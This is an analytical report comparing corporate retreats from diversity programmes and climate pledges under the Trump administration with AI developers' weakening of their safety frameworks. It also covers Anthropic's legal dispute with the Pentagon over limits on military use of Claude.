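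### The federal campaign against diversity programmes

Trump put much more direct pressure on diversity programmes. He signed *Executive Order 14173* on 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Biden's AI order. It directed agencies to "combat illegal private-sector DEI preferences, mandates, policies, programs, and activities". Each agency had to identify up to nine potential investigations of large companies, universities, foundations and similar bodies.

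Trump also ordered agencies to put a certification in every contract and grant. The recipient has to certify that it runs no DEI programme that violates federal anti-discrimination law. This gives the government a way to use the False Claims Act, under which a company is liable if it knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money. A case could develop like this:

1. A company signs a contract with the certification. It also agrees that obeying anti-discrimination law is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is one of the things the government has to prove in court.
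2. An employee thinks the company's mentoring scheme, which is open only to women, is illegal, and sues on the government's behalf.
3. The Justice Department decides whether to take over the case.
4. If the claim succeeds, the company can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and the employee gets a share.

Trump did not define which programmes were illegal, so a cautious contractor had reason to end lawful ones too.

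In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay more than $17 million to settle such a case. The Justice Department had accused the company of tying executives' bonuses to demographic targets and adjusting its interview criteria to produce diverse lists of candidates (Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy, 2026, *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*). IBM admitted no wrongdoing. The allegations covered conduct going back to 2019, so ending a programme after the election would not by itself remove a company's risk.

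Trump tightened the requirement in March 2026. *Executive Order 14398* (Federal Register, 2026) requires contractors to open their records to the government and report subcontractors that may be breaking the rules. Contractors can lose their contracts and their eligibility for new ones. Trump complained in the order that some organisations still ran DEI activities and "often attempt to conceal their efforts to do so". A month earlier, Andrea Lucas of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had written to the leaders of the 500 largest US companies. She warned that programmes with new labels such as "Belonging" could be just as illegal as the old ones.

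### Who withdrew and who held

According to HR Dive, McDonald's and Meta cut back their diversity programmes after the election but before the January 2025 executive order, and Target and BlackRock did so after it. Companies had begun cutting back earlier, after the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action in university admissions in 2023.

Apple, Costco, Delta Air Lines and Dollar Tree did not change their diversity programmes, according to CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them*. A conservative think tank that owned Costco shares had proposed that the company report on the risks of its programmes. The board opposed the proposal, and 98% of the votes cast on 23 January 2025 went against it.

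Keeping their diversity programmes does not seem to have hurt these companies. Jacob Grumbach, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author compared S&P 500 companies before and after the January order and found that those that kept their programmes did as well in share price and revenue as those that wound them down. In Colvin (2026), *Companies that roll back DEI don’t perform better financially, study says*, a public policy scholar concludes that large corporations "appear to have folded under pressure for no financial gain".

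That conclusion may be too harsh. Companies chose their own responses, and those with the most federal contracts or the riskiest programmes had the best reasons to retreat, so Costco's results cannot show what would have happened to a defence contractor that did the same.

### Words and conduct

Researchers have counted what companies disclose about diversity more often than what they do about it. In the table, the figures for annual reports come from Delikat and colleagues, and those for women on boards come from Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025). The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) published the figures on board candidates. Fox News (2026) reported those on the Corporate Equality Index, a ranking of workplace policies for LGBTQ employees. Most of the 2026 figures cover only the first months of the year.

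| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 annual reports with any diversity-related content | 97% | – | 55% |
| S&P 500 annual reports using "DEI" or a similar term | 90% | – | 8% |
| S&P 500 companies disclosing how many women are on the board | 91% | 60% | – |
| S&P 500 companies with a policy of including women and people of colour among board candidates | 40.6% | 21.7% | 12.1% |
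| Fortune 500 companies taking part in the Corporate Equality Index | – | 377 | 131 |

The term "DEI" almost vanished from annual reports, but more than half of the companies still wrote about the subject. Of these, 75% used the word "inclusion" and 53% used "culture". Disclosures about equal pay stayed roughly the same. *DEI in Transition* (Jones and Marchis-Mouren, 2025) attributes the new language to legal and other risks. In a survey described in *DEI Isn't Dead* (Hill, 2026), 80% of US organisations said they remained committed to inclusion, though they had nothing to lose by saying so.

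Board appointments are better evidence of conduct because a company cannot relabel them. WSJ's *DEI Rules That Changed Corporate Boards Are Vanishing* reports that nearly three-quarters of the directors who joined S&P 500 boards in 2025 were men and about four in five were white, about the same as in 2016. In 2021, 40% of new directors were women and 45% were not white. Here companies dropped the practice as well as the words, although the decline from the 2021 peak may have started before Trump's order.

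Climate policy has more examples of companies that only became quieter. PwC found that many companies had changed how they talked about sustainability but not what they did. Leading American firms also kept publishing sustainability reports in 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026).

Weakening or dropping a public pledge can still matter later. e-mc2.gr's *No major banks have yet committed to stop funding new oil* describes how some banks replaced "commitment" or "target" with "ambition" or "aspiration", which a bank can miss without breaking a promise. One critic told Sierra Club that after Wells Fargo abandoned its commitments, it was hard for anyone "to hold them accountable". A practice may therefore continue for a few years after a company drops its pledge, then end without attracting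 much attention.

Several leading AI developers did nearly the opposite with their safety frameworks, keeping the documents but weakening the pause commitments in them.

### Antitrust, activists and group exit

Antitrust law helps explain why climate alliances collapsed while companies' own targets survived. It restricts agreements between competitors, so a company could reduce its legal risk by leaving an alliance and still keep the targets it had set alone. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. The states cited the firms' participation in climate groups as evidence. BlackRock left the asset managers' initiative about six weeks later and mentioned legal inquiries from public officials, according to SDG News.

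Each exit also made the next one easier. When only a few large American banks remained in the alliance, politicians could single them out, and a bank that left in January attracted less criticism than the first to leave. Financial companies similarly lagged behind other sectors in dropping diversity disclosures, then largely caught up. In 2025, only 4% of financial companies in the S&P 500 removed all diversity content from their annual reports, compared with 19% of the whole index. By early 2026, 60% of financial companies still had such content, close to the 55% for the index.

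Activists were pressing companies to drop these pledges before the election. In 2024 the conservative campaigner Robby Starbuck publicised the diversity policies of Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and rural stores, and the company soon dropped both its diversity goals and its emissions targets. Biden was still president, so federal pressure cannot explain that reversal. Such a campaign probably works best on a company with many conservative customers.

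States have also put pressure on firms that advise investors. In May 2026 Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia sued Institutional Shareholder Services, which recommends how shareholders should vote, alleging that it put ESG and diversity goals ahead of investors' interests. But sixteen state attorneys general issued guidance defending lawful diversity programmes, and a company that abandons such a programme may face an ordinary discrimination suit.

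### The 2017 climate pledges

Eight years earlier, companies had responded very differently to a hostile president. On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Four days later more than 1,200 governors, mayors, companies, investors and universities published a declaration, "We Are Still In", promising to keep supporting the agreement's goals. The companies included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, all four of which later made the White House's AI commitments.

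Signing was fairly safe for companies because Trump had withdrawn the government's promise but had not told them to withdraw theirs, and no contract depended on their silence. Signing also required little of them, since the declaration set no targets for individual companies. Many customers and employees approved of it. The governors and mayors who signed could also pass their own climate rules, so companies that expected more regulation may have been right.

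Companies came under more pressure in an earlier dispute over car emissions. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter limits than Trump planned. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, but the carmakers kept to the agreement, and the department dropped the investigation in February 2020. Unlike the banks, which had only one another for support, the carmakers had the backing of a powerful state whose market was too large to ignore.

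Companies' individual climate targets generally survived in both 2017 and 2025, so the two years differed mostly in joint public declarations. AI companies made no comparable joint declaration when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

In 2025 the government attacked diversity programmes and climate alliances, but it mostly stopped asking for AI safety pledges. Companies can break a pledge more easily when the government is indifferent to it, but they are not penalised for keeping it, as they can be when the government is hostile. IBM paid $17 million over its diversity programmes but nothing over its AI promises, and no agency made contractors certify that they did no red-teaming.

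Companies should therefore find AI pledges easier to keep than climate or diversity pledges, other things being equal. The survival of so many climate targets under a hostile government is some evidence that AI pledges will last. But many climate targets are not due until 2030 or 2050, and using less energy saves a company money straight away, whereas a developer that pauses loses sales, and possibly its lead, within weeks. Climate targets are a reasonable guide to whether companies will continue routine safety testing, but a poor guide to whether they will keep commitments to pause.

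The diversity campaign is more relevant where the government objects to a developer's own rules, as it did in its dispute with Anthropic over military use. The government pressed one company in that case. If it made every contractor certify that its models had no such restrictions, many developers would probably change at least their public policies within two years, judging by how companies responded to the diversity campaign. Some would probably hold out, as Costco did, but an AI developer with large defence contracts would have more to lose than Costco, which sells mainly to the public.

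An AI developer's silence about safety is also easier to interpret than a company's silence about diversity. A company that stopped writing about diversity in 2026 may have kept its programmes but stopped publicising them to avoid legal trouble. AI developers rarely face that risk when they describe their safeguards, and California requires the largest ones to publish a good deal about them. Developers sometimes have good security reasons to withhold details, but there are fewer innocent explanations for no longer mentioning a whole area of safety work.

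Joint promises carry an antitrust risk that a single company's promise does not. Leading developers have said they would support a pause if their rivals stopped too, and antitrust law is meant to cover agreements of that kind between competitors. Trump's approval makes a federal case over the White House Accord unlikely for now, but it does not exempt the six companies from antitrust law, and states could still sue, as they did with BlackRock.

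## Whether lost federal pressure or competition explains the changes

Federal hostility is a plausible cause of the retreat from climate alliances and diversity programmes. AI developers, however, weakened their safety frameworks while the federal government was mostly indifferent to those frameworks, and other things changed at the same time. Three possible explanations for the weakening predict different patterns.

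| Explanation | When changes should come | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Lost federal pressure | After the November 2024 election, mostly after January 2025 | Costly promises, above all on subjects Washington had raised |
| Competition | When rivals catch up, whoever is president | Promises that cost most in a race, often through a competitor clause |
| Legal duty | Shortly before a law takes effect | Documents become fuller where the law requires them |

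Either lost federal pressure or competition could be expected to weaken companies' commitments to pause, because a pause is expensive. But the federal government had never asked for a pause, either in the 2023 White House commitments or in Executive Order 14110.

### The changes in order

| Date | Government action | Change to a framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | Anthropic publishes the first framework | – |
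| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | – | – |
| 15 October 2024 | – | Anthropic widens its escape clause to cover rivals | Weaker |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | – | – |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | – | – |
| 15 April 2025 | – | OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Weaker |
| 14 May 2025 | – | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Weaker |
| August 2025 | EU duties for model developers begin | xAI replaces its draft | Fuller |
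| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic has just published a compliance document | Fuller |
| 24 February 2026 | The Pentagon gives Anthropic an ultimatum on military use | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Weaker |
| April 2026 | – | Meta and Google DeepMind publish new versions | Disputed |
| 29 April 2026 | – | Anthropic lets its trustees request outside reviews | Stronger |
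| 28 May 2026 | – | OpenAI publishes a document for legal compliance | Fuller |
| June 2026 | Trump sets up voluntary reviews; officials force a model off the market | – | – |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord | The companies promise outside audits | Stronger, but outside the frameworks |

The October 2024 change is the hardest to explain by lost federal pressure because it came before the presidential election, unless Anthropic was anticipating a Trump victory. But the company apparently still thought federal regulation was possible, since it promised to push for regulation if it ever used the new clause.

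OpenAI added its competitor clause three months after Trump revoked Biden's order. That timing fits the explanation that federal pressure was lost, but the clause's wording fits competition. The timing is weak evidence for either explanation, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1, on the same day as the revocation.

Anthropic's change to its security standard may be the best evidence that lost federal pressure mattered. The White House had asked companies to protect model weights against insiders, and Anthropic loosened its standard for insider threats less than four months after the revocation. But the standard was about to take effect, so the burden of complying could explain the change just as well.

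When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it blamed both politics and competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, emphasised competition. Gallagher reports that he told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies' explanations deserve some caution, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that they expected no punishment. But Anthropic had less reason to invent a complaint about federal policy, since such a complaint could only annoy the administration.

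The retreats that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found at Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to date. Meta published a new version of its framework on 7 April 2026 and Google DeepMind did so on 17 April, both after METR's comparison. Any change in wording probably came with these versions, well over a year after the revocation.

Legal duty explains fairly well why the documents are fuller, but a company can commit to less in a fuller document. Anthropic's compliance document covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the capability thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy leave out cyberattacks. Yet Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" than the policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law widened the range of dangers Anthropic wrote about but let the company decide how much to promise.

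Federal pressure for safety returned in June 2026. If its absence had caused Anthropic and OpenAI to weaken their pledges, they should have begun to restore their old terms, but they had not done so by early December. The audits in the Accord slightly support the lost-pressure explanation. All this is weak evidence, because the new pressure differed from the old. Officials acted against particular models and asked for better controls, while Trump ruled out "guardrails", so a company that weakened a pause commitment had little more to fear than before.

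### What so few cases can show

Three of the four clearly dated weakenings came after the revocation, which may look like strong evidence that it caused them. Suppose instead that all four had fallen at random between 19 September 2023, when Anthropic's first framework took effect, and 5 December 2026. About 58.3% of that period came after the revocation. The chance that at least three of the four would fall in it is

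4 × 0.583³ × 0.417 + 0.583⁴ ≈ 0.45

so the same pattern would appear nearly half the time by accident. Even this calculation flatters the evidence. Anthropic made three of the four changes, so they are not independent, and far fewer companies had a framework to weaken before 2025.

The causes also affect one another. When a law binding every developer became less likely, competition became a stronger reason to drop a promise to pause, even if rivals had not changed. It may therefore be impossible to determine how much each cause contributed.

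Competition explains what companies changed better than lost federal pressure does. Companies loosened promises to pause and made some safeguards depend on what rivals do, but they mostly kept the less demanding work that the federal government had asked for, such as red-teaming and public reports. The timing of the changes is less informative. The revocation may have contributed, but the timing rules it out as the only cause.

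### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the government, previously indifferent to one company's limits, tried to remove them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department gave the company a security clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million with those terms in place.

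In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war on its own, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI would make possible in surveillance. The dispute then escalated quickly:

- **9 January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.
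- **24 February:** He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February:** Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
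- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Biden had used the same act to make developers report on their safety tests.

Anthropic published its new Responsible Scaling Policy, without the pause commitment, on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The ultimatum probably had little to do with the change, because Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, and the limits on military use were in the company's contracts, not in the policy.

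The refusal led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on 28 February. Anthropic did not give in even though a rival was ready to take its place, so competition cannot explain everything it does with its promises. The company told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected to lose staff and customers if it gave way under a public threat.

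#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in San Francisco but lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

| | District court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
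|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one |

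District Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a version already in use. Judge Lin took this as evidence that the company posed no special danger. But the appeals court answered that Anthropic trains each new version and that the department could not keep using old ones forever.

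That reasoning could apply to almost any developer that trains its own models and restricts their use. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also become more careful about publicising their disputes with the department, in which case the next company to drop a limit may do so quietly.

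The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

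Anthropic has kept the two limits so far, but it has lost the customer they were meant to restrain. Even Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. A company can therefore keep such a promise only if it can do without the contract, and Anthropic had other customers and a product that officials still wanted. In April, while the lawsuits continued, Anthropic was discussing with the White House how the government might use Mythos, its new model that is exceptionally good at hacking.

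### How other developers dropped their bans on military use

Most of Anthropic's rivals had already loosened their rules on military work. The Future of Life Institute lists the main changes.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Change | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Removed in January 2024; a ban on developing or using weapons remained | Biden |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Exception for US agencies and contractors, 4 November 2024 | Biden |
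| Google | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Removed on 4 February 2025 | Trump |

xAI had no ban to remove and sought government work from the start.

OpenAI and Meta acted before the 2024 election, so a loss of federal pressure under Trump cannot explain their decisions. The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted the military to use more AI. OpenAI set out its approach to national security work on 24 October 2024, the same day that Biden's White House issued a memorandum on the subject. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. A developer that kept its ban on military use would have missed out on this money while its rivals received it.

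Google's rule against weapons work lasted longest. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It followed them at least once when doing so was costly, withdrawing from bidding for a $10 billion cloud contract partly because of them. In April 2026 about 600 employees again urged Google to hold back from military work, but by 1 May it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model on classified networks.

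Public criticism still had some effect at OpenAI. After a backlash over its February 2026 deal, the company added a term against intentionally using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. The term resembles one of the limits Anthropic had fought to keep, although the word "intentionally" makes it less strict.

Anthropic's limits on military use are narrow. Press reports have linked Claude to the targeting of a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use had not crossed the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

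### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dated internal records would help most in deciding between the two explanations. Karnofsky began his push in February 2025, a month after both the revocation and the release of DeepSeek's R1. Drafts and board papers from that time could show which event the company was reacting to. Lawsuits or the FTC's inquiry might eventually make them public.

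Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates also have safety frameworks and offer a possible comparison. They face some of the same competition as the American companies but depend less on American regulators. If they weakened their promises as much as the American companies did, lost federal pressure would be a poor explanation for the changes. But they are well behind the frontier, where a pause would set a company back the most.

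Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which could make federal regulation more likely without slowing any rival developer. That may allow a better test of the two explanations. If developers then restore their pause commitments before any law binds their competitors, the threat of regulation probably mattered more than it now appears.

The contracts would be the most useful evidence about limits on military use. The companies that replaced Anthropic have agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks, but the public cannot check what else they promised or gave up.
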